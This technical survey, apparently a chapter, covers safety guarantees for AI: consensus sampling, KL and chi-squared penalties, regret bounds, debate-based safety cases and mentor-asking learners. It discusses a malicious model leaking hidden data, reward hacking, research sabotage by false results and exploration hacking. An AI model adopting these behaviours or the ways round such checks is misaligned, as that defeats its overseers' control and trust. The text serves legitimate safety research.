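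The experiment ran consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, two ordinary and one that hid a 20-digit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned a doctored picture. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with one round and on none with four. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same image model sampled twice, so they overlapped completely.

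Separately developed language models may hardly overlap on long answers. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found little overlap even between models trained the same way. If Z is one in a million, 100 rounds almost always end in abstention, and continuing until an answer appears allows a ratio of up to a million. The method is more practical for short, constrained answers, such as yes or no, or a chemical formula. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest that large models could supply short hints to a small trusted model, which would write the answer.

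*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling's frequent abstention and points out that colluding models can suppress good answers by giving them very low probabilities. Collusion doesn't break the bound, but it raises the share of harmful answers among those that get through. The paper's variant never abstains. After R rejections it returns one of the rejected outputs, which adds (1 − Z)^R × ρ to the risk, where ρ is the chance that this fallback output is harmful. The paper treats this term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But when Z is one in a million and R is 100, the term nearly equals ρ, which the bound does not limit. The variant therefore loses the guarantee in the cases where consensus sampling would have abstained.

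Neither method helps if the safe models share a fault. An attacker using a hidden trigger must plant it in more than k − s models, which may be hard. But some jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work on many models at once. On such a prompt, the average risk of the safest s models is already high, and the bound is a multiple of that average.

### The KL penalty limits an average

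Penalties that keep a language model close to a reference model, usually its base model, set a looser limit. During reinforcement learning, developers subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the new model's KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the reference model. This divergence, measured in nats, is the average natural logarithm of the density ratio over the new model's own outputs.

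*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. This policy multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no output can become more than e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times more likely than under the reference model, but there is no such limit if rewards have no upper bound.

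A limit on the average log ratio allows far more harm than a limit on the ratio itself. Suppose again that the trusted source does harm once in 10,000 outputs. A system that does harm with probability h, and otherwise behaves as the source does, has a KL divergence of

**h × ln(h / 0.0001) + (1 − h) × ln((1 − h) / 0.9999).**

Suppose the trusted source does harm with probability 1 in 10,000. A ratio cap of 100 limits the system's probability of harm to 1 in 100, and its KL divergence from the source to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A KL budget of 5 nats allows a probability of harm of up to about 0.61, which is 61 times as high, even though the two limits on divergence are close. With a budget of 9.3 nats, the system could do harm every time.

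Errors in the reward can push training towards these worst cases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty works well if the errors have light tails, meaning that extreme errors are extremely rare. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn very high measured reward while being no more useful than the reference model. Suppose one response in a million gets a mistaken reward of 10 million. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006 nats to the KL divergence but raises its contribution to average reward from 10 to 10,000, without making the model more useful. A companion post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, notes that capping the ratio, as quantilizers do, still gives a real benefit when the errors are heavy-tailed.

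### Proxies that stop tracking the goal

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a measure stricter than KL but looser than a cap. They assume that the training reward is a proxy that has correlation r with the true reward on the situations and actions a base policy encounters. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes while people drive normally. But a policy that maximises average speed makes its cars block the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramps is stuck.

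They therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence, which equals the average density ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. Because it averages the ratio instead of its logarithm, a few very large ratios cost much more. The difference between the three limits grows as the trusted source gets safer:

| Limit on the system | Most harm allowed if the source does harm once in 10,000 | Most harm allowed if the source does harm once in 1,000,000 |
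|---|---|---|
| Ratio never above 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 10% | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 5 nats | 61% | 41% |

Any system that satisfies the cap also satisfies the other two limits. Making the source 100 times safer makes the capped system 100 times safer too, but it lowers the worst case under the KL budget by only about a third.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves over the base policy, given the correlation, the gain in proxy reward and the chi-squared divergence. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case over every true reward with the assumed correlation. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, they get

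**true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).**

With a correlation r of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the divergence is 5, the same proxy gain guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.4. Policies trained on this worst case had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' policies in all five test environments. Both theorems require the new policy to stay within the situations the base policy sometimes reaches and the actions it sometimes takes there, since the true reward for anything else could be arbitrarily bad. Someone also has to supply a value for r, although nobody can observe the true reward.

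What is compared also matters. Language-model training usually compares two policies' action probabilities in each situation, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In a diabetes-care simulation, the proxy reward favoured spending less on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but patients' glucose drifted far out of the healthy range.

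The true score in that simulation, in thousands, was −72.6 for the base policy and −599 after training with no penalty. Training with a KL penalty on actions scored −73.4, about the same as the base policy. The chi-squared penalty on situations and actions scored −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. For a chatbot that answers single prompts, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations and actions. The chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 in that setting and the KL penalty 16.81, a gap smaller than the spread between KL training runs. The score for each penalty comes from the best of several penalty strengths, and a developer who can't see the true reward would have to guess which strength is best.

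### A trusted person and a model of that person

Everything so far assumes that p is the trusted source's distribution. A person's exact probabilities are unavailable, so developers use a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitation does not guarantee staying close to the person.

Suppose a pharmacist would never dispense a certain lethal combination, but the imitation gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The imitation is still excellent by the usual measure, because training mainly penalises it for giving too little probability to things the pharmacist does. A system with a ratio cap of 100 against the imitation may then dispense the combination one time in ten, which would make its ratio against the pharmacist infinite.

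The gap is widest in situations that the training data don't cover. An ideal imitator considers every hypothesis that fits the record, giving more weight to simpler ones. One hypothesis is that the pharmacist behaves as recorded until the first day that all the phones fail, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. If the phones have never all failed, the record contains no evidence against this. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to write down, the imitator must give this hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the same hypothesis without the clause. A system that switches to maximising reward on that day therefore diverges from the imitator by about 14 nats at the switch, and by almost nothing afterwards, however long it continues. More data help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep turning up.

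This theorem concerns an idealised learner that no computer can run, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student. Another played a teacher and was trained by reinforcement learning, with reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. When total KL divergence was limited to 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments), the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, giving the teacher half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence occurred in the first few turns. GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the untrained teacher better in 89 per cent of comparisons.

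With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher went silent less consistently, but the judge still preferred the untrained teacher 85 per cent of the time. Within that budget, training can make a behaviour certain if it originally occurred in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent throughout as many as one conversation in 22,000, so the trained teacher is probably further from real teachers than from the model of them. The experiment supports the claim that training can amplify simple behaviour that people rarely or never show. It doesn't test Cohen and colleagues' further assumption that the policies with the highest rewards are simple.

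Their remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis about the person that is still plausible, much as consensus sampling relies on the lowest probabilities among its models. With high probability, the imitator's probabilities never exceed the person's own, so a limit on how far the system departs from the imitator also limits how far it departs from the person. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the system asks a human for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested it experimentally.

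### Harm across many outputs, and what caution costs

If each output can be at most R times more likely than under the trusted source, a sequence of outputs can still exceed that cap. With a cap of 100, a particular pair can be up to 10,000 times more likely, and a particular set of five up to 10 billion times more likely. This matters when harm requires a combination of outputs, such as several harmless-looking pieces of code that form a virus together. If every output does its own separate damage, total expected damage is still at most R times the trusted source's.

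Information leaked through hidden messages also adds up across answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that consensus sampling lets a malicious model leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer. With R = 3 that is 2 bits, so after 34 answers their bound no longer rules out the leak of an entire 67-bit card number. MIRI likewise acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends them to tasks with many steps, but it assumes a form of independence between the costs, which excludes harms that depend on a combination of steps.

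A designer can cap the whole sequence instead. A cap of 100 spread evenly over 1,000 outputs lets each one be at most about 1.005 times as likely as under the trusted source, so the system can do little more than imitate that source. Cohen and colleagues recommend budgeting for the total because, when they lengthened the conversations without raising the 20-nat budget, the teacher's replies were empty more often even though the average divergence per token had fallen.

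The same limits also restrict good outputs. If a trusted mathematician would find a certain proof once in a million attempts, a system with a cap of 100 would find it at most once in 10,000. Consensus sampling will usually reject a brilliant answer that only one model could have produced, and Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because that model might be the malicious one. Cohen and colleagues expect their remedy to allow performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe, but they don't claim that it would let a system reach its full ability.

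## The best policy in hindsight as the comparator

A regret bound needs no trusted source, unlike a cap on density ratios. The designer lists candidate policies, called the comparator class, without knowing which are good. The learner must then do nearly as well as the candidate that turns out to be best in hindsight.

Adding a better policy to the comparison class raises the standard the learner must meet. A pharmacy chain could put its current process, a model of its most careful pharmacist and eight vendors' systems into one class, and a regret bound would guarantee that the learner does nearly as well as the best of the ten. Defenders also value these bounds because they assume so little. The methods that improve on a baseline need the environment to stay as it was when the log was made. In contrast, Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, point out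 that their proof makes no assumption about the sequence of events, which may even depend on the learner's current preferences.

### External regret and multiplicative weights

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the standard setting, in which a learner picks one of K actions in each of T rounds and then sees what every action would have earned. An action can be "follow policy 3 on this request", so the setting also covers classes of policies. External regret is regret against the best single action over all T rounds.

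A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round goes to zero as T grows, on every possible sequence of rewards. An algorithm that always picks the action with the best record so far is not no-regret. With two actions, an adversary can give a reward of 0 to whichever action the algorithm is about to pick and 1 to the other. The algorithm then earns nothing, while one of the two actions earns at least T/2. The same strategy works against every deterministic algorithm, so a no-regret algorithm has to randomise.

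Multiplicative weights does this in three steps:

1. Give every policy a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
3. See which policies would have made an error, and multiply each of their weights by 1 − η, where η is a learning rate of at most 1/2.

For errors that each cost 1, the theorem of Arora, Hazan and Kale says that, for every policy in the class,

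**learner's expected errors ≤ (1 + η) × that policy's errors + (ln K)/η.**

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at K. Whenever the learner is likely to err, much of the weight is on policies that err, so the total shrinks. But the total cannot fall below the best policy's weight, which is (1 − η) raised to the number of errors it has made. If the learner made many more errors than the best policy, the total would fall below that weight.

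Suppose the best of ten policies makes 6 errors in 10,000 requests. With η = 1/2, the bound is 9 + 4.6, or about 14 errors. If the class held a million policies and the best still made 6 errors, the bound would be about 37. The second term grows with the logarithm of K, the number of policies, so a designer can use a very large class.

The right η depends on how many errors the best policy will make, which nobody knows in advance. If it makes 400, the bound is 605 errors with η = 1/2 and about 461 with η = 0.08. A common alternative is to set η from T and K alone. For Hedge, a close relative of the algorithm, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound on expected regret of √(2T ln K). With K = 10 policies and T = 10,000 requests, that is 215 errors more than the best policy makes, which is a poor guarantee when the best policy makes 6.

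The algorithm also has to learn what each policy would have done on every request and whether that would have been right. A pharmacy could provide this feedback by having someone check each prescription afterwards. A learner that sees only the result of its own choice has to try the other policies to find out how well they perform.

### Swap regret and strategic opponents

External regret compares the learner with one action used in every round. Swap regret compares it with every rule of the form "whenever I did a, do b instead", where each action can have a different replacement. With three actions there are 27 such rules, counting the one that changes nothing. External regret covers only the three that replace every action with the same one.

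The larger set of comparators matters when someone else profits from the learner's choices and knows how it learns. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, measure such an opponent's success against the Stackelberg value. This is the most the opponent could average per round by announcing its strategy, which may be random, and letting the learner make its best response. Under mild conditions, an opponent can get at least about this much from any no-regret learner. It cannot get noticeably more if any one of the following holds:

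- the two players' payoffs always add up to the same constant;
- the learner has only two actions;
- the learner has low swap regret.

Otherwise the opponent may be able to do better. Deng and colleagues prove this for "mean-based" learners, which almost always choose an action whose record so far is at or near the best, including multiplicative weights. In their example game, each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's. One small payoff is set here at 0.01.

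| Opponent's choice | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the opponent announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the opponent loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, Right gives the opponent an average of at most 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

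Suppose the game runs for a million rounds, with the opponent playing Top for the first half and Bottom for the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the learner always picks the action with the highest running total. It plays Left throughout the first half, and Left's total reaches 5,000. After the opponent switches, Left loses 1 per round, so its total falls to 0 after 5,000 rounds. Right, whose total has stayed at 0, then takes the lead. Mid would now earn 1 per round, but it starts the second half at −500,000 and catches up only at the end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 495,000 rounds, and the opponent collects about 990,000 from a game in which it should have got nothing.

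The learner's external regret is zero, because its total is 0 and no single action would have earned more. Its swap regret is about 495,000, because playing Mid in every round where it played Right would have earned 1 in each of those rounds. The learner would pass an audit based on external regret, even though the opponent spent half the game building up a record and the other half exploiting it.

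*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any algorithm without low swap regret there is some game in which an opponent can gain far more than the Stackelberg value. The stronger guarantee is achievable, because a known construction turns any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. However, *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that when the opponent is also learning, insisting on low swap regret can leave the learner with less reward, even though it limits how much the opponent can gain by manipulation.

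### Policy regret and environments that react

Swap regret still treats the opponent's moves as fixed, but the opponent would probably have changed its plan if the learner had really played Mid. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that the usual comparison describes an impossible situation in which the environment reacts to the learner's original moves even though the learner plays different ones.

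This lets an algorithm achieve low regret either by doing well or by making every alternative look bad. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an algorithm that finds an action after which the environment always imposes the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the learner does then. If the algorithm repeats that action forever, it keeps incurring the maximum loss, but its regret stops growing because every alternative scores just as badly.

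A prescribing system could do this by accident. Suppose it starts patients on an addictive painkiller, and they then do badly on anything else. At each later visit, the painkiller is the best choice given their addiction. External regret is low, even though the patients would have been much better off never taking the drug.

Policy regret corrects the comparison. It is the learner's total loss minus the loss it would have had if it had followed the best policy from the start and the environment had reacted to that policy. In the painkiller case, the comparator is a patient who never became addicted.

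Policy regret is the better measure, but it is harder to keep low. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, when losses may depend on all of the learner's past actions. If losses depend only on the last m rounds, the learner can repeat each chosen action for a batch of more than m rounds and learn only from the batch's average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, the losses are the same as if the learner had always taken that action, so most of the average reflects the comparison that policy regret requires. Learning is slower with this method. For a learner that chooses among K actions and sees only its own losses, the bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. Leaving constants aside, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds.

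### The trap

The impossibility proof uses an environment in which the learner's first action fixes the loss in every later round. The same difficulty arises without an adversary. Suppose a learner must choose between two untried actions, left and right. One leads to a reward of 1 in every round, while the other permanently ends all reward, and the learner cannot find out beforehand which is which. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of this example and calls the two outcomes heaven and hell.

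Say the learner picks the wrong action at the start of 10,000 rounds. Its regret depends on whose path the comparator follows.

| Comparator | Comparator's reward | Learner's reward | Regret | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action at each point on the learner's own path | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Best policy on its own path | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 1 |

On the learner's own path, a better choice would have earned 1 in the first round. After that, every action earns 0, so no other choice would do better and the learner's regret stops growing. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that this measure counts an agent that has fallen into hell as successful.

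Regret measured against the best policy's own path grows with time for every possible learner. Let q be the probability that the learner goes left. The learner's expected regret is 10,000q if left is the trap and 10,000(1 − q) if right is the trap. These add up to 10,000, so at least one is 5,000 or more. Doubling the number of rounds doubles both the total and this minimum. More computing power or a better algorithm makes no difference, because the learner must choose before it has any information about which side is the trap.

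Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that traps don't exist. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) assumes that switching to the best policy at any time recovers most of the value. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or measure regret only from wherever the learner has ended up. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, objects that measuring regret this second way takes as given any trap the learner has already fallen into. Algorithms designed to keep that regret low across broad classes of environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

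*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in the long run in any environment from a very general class. Such agents must keep trying everything, so every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible to bring about.

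This matters little for a system that picks advertisements, where a bad choice loses one click. But for performing surgery or controlling a spacecraft, regret measured along the learner's own path leaves out the main danger.

Regret against the best policy's path can penalise caution as heavily as disaster. Suppose the learner may also wait forever and earn 0. Waiting has a regret of 10,000 in either world, the same as falling into the trap. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 5,000, so a learner that minimises worst-case expected regret will toss the coin rather than wait. It would prefer to wait only if the trap lost more than 1 per round instead of earning nothing. To do better than waiting or tossing a coin, the learner needs outside information, for example from a mentor who already knows which action is safe.

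### Debate and continued training

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) propose a safety argument for advanced AI that uses a regret bound and tries to ensure that the setting contains no traps. They consider an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results.

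The company trains the agent through debate. Two models argue over whether an answer is right, a simulated human judge settles the points that remain in dispute, and the reward depends on the outcome. If honesty is the best strategy in this game and training gets close to the point where neither side can improve, the agent should be wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.

That fraction could rise once the agent meets new kinds of task, so the company continues to debate every answer and action during use, and retrains the agent after every k decisions. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost. With a perfect training objective, Buhl and colleagues say, the agent's total shortfall from an aligned system would grow no faster than ρk√T. Allowing for the errors that debate leaves behind, their bound becomes

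**shortfall of order ρk√T + ρε′T.**

Because of the added term, the bound is not a no-regret guarantee. If ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, and we ignore constants, both terms are 10,000 after a million decisions. After 100 million, the first term is 100,000 and the added term is a million. The average shortfall per decision falls towards 0.01 rather than zero. Continued training removes the shortfall from adapting to new tasks, but not the errors that the judge systematically fails to catch.

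The argument therefore also needs a setting that can tolerate those errors. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error and argue that effective sabotage would take at least Z bad actions within one run, more than the agent's error rate allows. The strength of this step depends on how errors are distributed across runs. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.001 and Z is 10. If errors are independent, about one run in nine million contains ten or more. But an agent that makes no errors in nine runs out of ten and ten errors in the other run has the same average error rate, and it sabotages a tenth of the company's research.

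Resetting the data centre makes coordination between runs harder but doesn't prevent this, because the agent can decide at random within each run. The company would need a limit on errors in every run, which an average doesn't provide.

Another gap concerns regret directly. A model might avoid trying a strategy during training so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. To rule this out, the company needs evidence that the model is not passing up much reward from strategies it hasn't tried. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for getting this evidence but say nobody yet knows how to do so reliably.

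They also say that the argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can cause great harm. They think carefully contained early systems could still do valuable alignment research under low-stakes conditions. Even for that setting, they work through only research sabotage in detail, and leave malicious code and the agent's escape to similar arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for seldom considering how to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, which is what safety-critical industries use such cases for.

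### Training against the largest regret

Regret can also serve as a training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses it against goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the main example, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese.

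Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose 1 per cent of the training mazes have cheese outside the corner, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01, so it is an acceptable result of training. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, it may fail every time. The paper's first theorem shows that this can happen whenever the share of training mazes with cheese outside the corner is no larger than the training error.

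Minimax regret training adds an adversary that tries to choose mazes where the mouse's regret is largest. Regret is the best achievable reward in a maze minus the mouse's reward. A mouse that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it isn't, so the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere. By the second theorem, a policy within 0.01 of the best possible worst-case regret is also within 0.01 of the best possible reward on every mix of mazes the adversary can choose. This holds because a policy that can see the whole maze could in principle have zero regret in every maze.

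The comparator is essential because an adversary that only minimised the mouse's reward could choose mazes where walls block off the cheese and the mouse can learn nothing. Regret in those mazes is zero because no policy could do better. For a similar reason, the method for improving on a baseline under uncertainty subtracts before taking the worst case, but it subtracts the old policy's value instead of the best policy's.

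Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze tasks. They varied the share of revealing mazes in the training mix from 10 per cent down to 0.001 per cent, then tested only on revealing mazes. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10 per cent to learn the right goal in two of the tasks and about 1 per cent in the third. In the corner task, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1 per cent. The strongest version, which could edit mazes and was given the true best score for each, performed well in all three tasks at every share above zero.

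A developer rarely knows the best achievable score, so the more realistic versions estimated it from the highest score the agent had ever reached in that maze. This worked badly in the most complex task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training mazes had many chests and few keys, while revealing mazes had many keys and few chests. High scores seldom happened by chance in the revealing mazes, so their estimated regret was too low and the adversary selected them too rarely. One regret-based method then did worse than ordinary training.

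The theorem also requires that the adversary can find or build the revealing situations and that the reward is correct in them. Both conditions are easier to meet in a maze than for a language model whose training reward comes from human judgement. When they hold, the guarantee is unusually strong for a regret bound because it applies to each situation separately, whether rare or common. However, with a training error of 0.01, the policy could still lose everything one time in a hundred in any given situation.

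### One rare, decisive act

Most regret bounds limit the total over many rounds, so they constrain any single round very little. With ten policies and a million rounds, Hedge's regret is at most about 2,146, or 0.002 per round. If the learner caused an irreversible disaster in one round, and the disaster counted as one ordinary error, its average regret would rise by 0.000001.

The designer can't make this bound rule out even one disaster by giving disasters a larger loss. If the largest possible loss is H instead of 1, the bound becomes H√(2T ln K), which still allows √(2T ln K) disasters. That number is above 1 even with two policies and one round.

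The bound for multiplicative weights is better if the class contains a policy that never causes a disaster. With ten policies and η = 1/2, the expected number of disasters is then at most 4.6, no matter how long the system runs. This is an excellent guarantee for faults that a company can repair, but no protection if the first disaster is unrecoverable. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes only if ρk, roughly the damage possible before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The data centre's walls and resets have to limit that damage, because the regret bound can't.

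### A class with no safe policy

Arora, Hazan and Kale write that the advisers in their setting "may or may not know what they are talking about". The regret guarantee holds either way, so low regret against a class of harmful policies is no more evidence of safety than matching a harmful baseline. Adding policies to the class raises the standard only if one of them is better than the best policy already there. Even a million variants of a flawed model may not raise it, because they may all share the same flaw.

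A designer who doubts every candidate can add "refuse every request" to the class. In the pharmacy example, where a correctly filled prescription scores 1 and a harmful error scores −300, this policy scores 0. The learner's expected score can then fall below 0 by at most its regret, however bad the other policies are.

The guaranteed reward is low at first. With two policies, refusal and a single model, and rewards that range over 301 points, Hedge's bound on loss for 10,000 requests is about 35,400 points. The current process loses 2,040 points over the same number of requests. Hedge's bound per request shrinks as 1/√T, so it drops below the current process's loss only after about three million requests, and the patients in those requests bear any harm from mistakes made during learning.

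## A mentor who can be asked as the comparator

A learner that can find out what an action does only by trying it has no defence against traps. People rarely learn dangerous work that way. A trainee pharmacist who is unsure about a dose asks a senior colleague, and so learns which doses kill without giving one to a patient. Some researchers want the same for AI systems. They think that where harm is irreversible, a learner should be nearly as safe as a mentor it can ask for help, and should need the mentor less over time.

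In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) envision the mentor as a doctor who supervises AI doctors, or a driver who can take over from a robotic car. They count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a single serious medical error.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

In each of T rounds, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, in which case it does what the mentor would do. The payoff of an action is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run, and the guarantee concerns the difference between two such products:

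**regret = mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over T rounds − learner's chance.**

The learner never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

Driving the average regret per round toward zero is not enough here, because small risks add up over many rounds. The table shows the chance that the learner causes a catastrophe at some point in the run if the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner adds a little risk in every round.

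| Extra risk in each round | 10,000 rounds | 1 million rounds | 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1/(100√T) | 63% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| 1/(10T) | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1/T^(4/3) | 4.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

In the second row, the risk per round approaches zero as runs get longer, which satisfies an ordinary no-regret guarantee, yet a catastrophe becomes nearly certain. The learner's safety approaches the mentor's only in the last row, where the total extra risk over all rounds also approaches zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as T grows. This limit compares separate runs of different lengths. The learner knows T in advance and is more cautious throughout a longer run.

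### Why a few questions are not enough

A mentor's answer is useful in other cases only if it also works when the situation is slightly different. If the mentor halves a dose for a patient whose kidney function is 40, halving it for a patient at 41 should be almost as safe as whatever the mentor would do there. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. Formally, using the mentor's answer from one situation in another lowers the payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

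Even with this assumption, they prove that, in general, if a learner asks in a shrinking share of rounds as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

The proof places all situations on a line and cuts the line into sections. The right action in each section is unrelated to the right action in its neighbours, so the learner has to guess in any section it hasn't asked about. Local generalisation keeps the risk from each wrong guess small, but the learner makes many. Suppose a run has a million rounds and 10,000 sections, with L = 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. Each wrong action adds a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average. The learner knows nothing about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance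 of getting through the run is about 1 in 77,000. Asking 10,000 well-placed questions would solve this case, but for longer runs the proof cuts the line into more sections than the learner has questions.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The impossibility can be avoided by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations on which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "halve the dose if kidney function is below c" have a VC dimension of 1, because given two patients, no such rule halves the dose only for the one with better kidney function. The policies in the impossibility proof can follow any pattern across the sections, so their VC dimension has no limit.

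For two possible actions, the algorithm works like this:

1. Use Hedge, the weighting method from online learning, to pick a policy from the class and see what action it proposes.
2. Among the earlier situations in which the mentor chose that action, find the one most similar to the present situation.
3. If it is close enough, take the proposed action. Otherwise ask the mentor, do as the mentor says and record the answer.
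4. Occasionally ask at random as well, so that Hedge can correct its weights.

Hedge limits how often the learner departs from what the mentor would do, and the distance check limits the damage from each departure. Suppose that a single number describes each situation and L = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a run of a million rounds, the learner departs from the mentor's policy about 100 times, at a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 each time, so the total risk is at most about 1 per cent. It asks questions in about 10 per cent of rounds. In a run of a billion rounds, it departs about 1,000 times, but the stricter distance check limits the risk to 1 in a million each time. The total risk is then at most about 0.1 per cent, and the learner asks questions in only about 3 per cent of rounds.

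The theorem also requires that the situations not cluster too tightly in any small region. If the class of policies is simple by a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, the situations can come in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. Ordinary online learning is possible under the same conditions. Plaut and colleagues conclude that a class of policies that can be learned when mistakes are harmless can also be learned when they may be catastrophic, provided the learner can ask for help.

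### Earning reward as well as avoiding disaster

A system can avoid every catastrophe and still be useless. The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could also earn high reward when its actions have permanent effects. In a 2025 sequel, Plaut and colleagues prove that it can.

The sequel also fixes the comparison with the mentor. In the earlier model, the mentor is evaluated in the situations that the learner meets. Any regret measured along the learner's own path in this way can fail to reflect the harm of falling into a trap. In the sequel, the mentor starts from the same state as the learner but follows its own path.

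The proof starts from any good algorithm for ordinary online learning and adds the distance check to make it safe. It then shows that the safe algorithm also earns high reward without further changes, because the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including one that counts drifting into states the mentor would have avoided as a catastrophe. In the version that adds payoffs instead of multiplying them, the learner's total loss of reward is at most T + 1 times its bound on catastrophe regret. If that bound is 0.01 over a million rounds, the learner loses at most about 10,000 of a possible million points.

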